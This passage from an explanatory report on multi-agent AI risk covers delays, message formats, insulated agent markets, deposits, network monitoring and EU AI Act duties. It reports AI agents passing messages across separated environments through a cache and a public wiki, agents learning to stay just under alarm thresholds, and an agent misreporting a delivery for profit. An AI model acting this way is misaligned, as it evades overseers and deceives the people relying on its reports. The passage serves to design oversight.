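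*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also suggests mandatory delays between a decision and its effect. These give people time to step in, but they can make a stable loop unstable. Suppose the retailer has 100 units too many of a product, and the price setter overcorrects by 20%, cutting the price enough to sell 120 extra. If the cut works immediately, the retailer ends up 20 units short, and the error shrinks to a fifth of its size each week. If every correction takes effect a week late, the stock follows

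*x*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *x*<sub>*t*</sub> − 1.2*x*<sub>*t*−1</sub>

and its swings grow by about 10% a week on average. It is therefore safer to delay edits to the code than routine corrections.

Staggering updates could help two cooperating owners whose systems behave like the fraud detector and the fraudsters' program, which settle if one of them learns faster but cycle if both do. One owner would deploy its faster version first, and the other would test its own faster version against it before deploying. The test would reveal the cycling only if it included the feedback between the two systems, and staggering wouldn't make the combination itself any safer.

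### Limits on what systems learn about each other

Fixed message formats would prevent the health-pricing problem. If the forecaster could send only a product number, a week and a predicted quantity, it couldn't pass on notes about customers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes such formats as one of the most useful controls because software can check every message against them. But the forecaster also couldn't warn the price setter about problems the format doesn't cover, such as a faulty batch of sales records.

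Access to code needs similar care. In the experiment by Duclaux and colleagues, a small increase in transparency sometimes led a whole population to start cooperating. Cooperation between competing price setters would be collusion, so the retailer has a reason to hide its price setter's code from rival systems, even if its own staff can read it.

### Insulated markets for agents

Tomašev and colleagues combine many of these controls in a proposal for virtual markets in which agents trade tasks and services. They don't expect any one safeguard to be enough, so they propose four layers.

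| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Shape how agents interact | Controlled connections to the outside, halts, identities tied to legal owners |
| Baseline agent safety | Set a minimum standard for entry | Reliable shutdown, resistance to malicious instructions |
| Monitoring and oversight | Find problems that the rules didn't prevent | Risk indicators, independent human overseers |
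| Regulation | Provide authority from outside the market | Liability, insurance, common standards |

If the retailer's agents worked in such a market, they would receive outside data only through approved connections, and a person would confirm important actions before they affected the real world. Each agent would register a role that determined what it could read and do. For high-stakes work, it would also have to put down a deposit, which it would lose if an independent overseer found its actions malicious or negligent.

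The deposit has to be large if detection is unlikely. Suppose an agent can gain $1,000 for its owner by misreporting a delivery, the owner keeps the gain even if the agent is caught, and the chance of being caught is 5%. The deposit must exceed $1,000/0.05 = $20,000 for the expected loss to outweigh the gain. Small firms may not be able to afford that, and a deposit won't prevent an accidental fault that neither the agent nor its owner knows about.

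The case for four layers depends on the layers failing for different reasons. If each layer independently misses 10% of dangerous events, 0.01% of those events get past all four. If the layers share a blind spot, that figure could be as high as 10%. Shared blind spots are a concern when several layers rely on language models. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

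Insulation also makes a market less useful. A completely sealed market couldn't sell the retailer's products, and every useful connection is also a way for harm to get out. Some connections may be accidental, like the software cache that OpenAI's agents used to communicate between environments meant to be separate.

Competition can weaken the market's rules too. Safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest certificates that would let safer agents charge more, but customers would have to be willing to pay for them. The market would also need central infrastructure, and anyone who gained control of it could switch off the safeguards. The proposal is a design without test results, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many parts of it still need development.

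### Watching the whole network

Tomašev and colleagues proposed signs of patchwork AGI that overseers could treat as warnings. A sudden jump in the difficulty of tasks a group can complete would be more worrying if the group were also gaining resources and coordinating more closely. The retailer could test its three systems on the same problems every month, first separately and then together. These tests could miss new skills that the problems don't cover.

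A map of which agents communicate could reveal a tight cluster. Suppose 100 agents send 10,000 messages and five of them exchange 4,000 of these among themselves. If senders and receivers were random, the expected number would be

10,000 × (5 × 4)/(100 × 99) ≈ 20

The five are clearly working closely together, but they may only be doing their assigned job. Someone would have to read the messages or examine the group's results to find out.

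A map of official channels would also not have shown the messages that OpenAI's agents left on a public wiki in 2026. Monitoring therefore has to cover every place where agents can write. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents may learn to stay just below a fixed alarm threshold, so they recommend changing the measures and hiding them from the agents. But hidden rules make it harder for honest owners to know what to avoid and for outsiders to check that the overseers are fair.

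### When different firms own the systems

The retailer can shut down, test or restore all three of its own systems, but not a supplier's forecaster. It may not know when the supplier has changed that forecaster. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that firms agree on common message formats, a shared test environment and a way to settle disputes. The retailer and supplier could agree to test their latest versions together before either deploys a major edit, but they would then have to work at the slower firm's pace and reveal something about their systems. If the supplier refused, the retailer could test with a stand-in for the forecaster, though the test's accuracy would depend on how well the retailer had guessed the forecaster's behavior.

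*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers set rules for how agents delegate tasks and study how failures could spread. It recommends that the organisations deploying the agents test the combined system, even if each agent has passed its own tests. This guidance doesn't settle who pays when two firms' systems cause harm together. Tomašev and colleagues suggest company law as a model for groups of agents, because it can hold a firm responsible for what its employees do collectively. But when a group's agents have several owners, there is no single firm to hold responsible unless the owners or the law create one.

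The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers both interactions between AI systems and changes that a system makes to itself, but mainly for uses that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 72, providers must monitor these systems after sale and, where relevant, analyse how they interact with other AI systems. Article 15 covers systems that keep learning, and requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, except when a learning system makes changes that its provider specified in advance. A provider would struggle to use that exception for a code optimiser allowed to rewrite almost anything.

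The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them. The 2024 text lists pricing life and health insurance for individuals as a high-risk use, but not pricing ordinary goods, so these duties would not cover the retailer's price setter.
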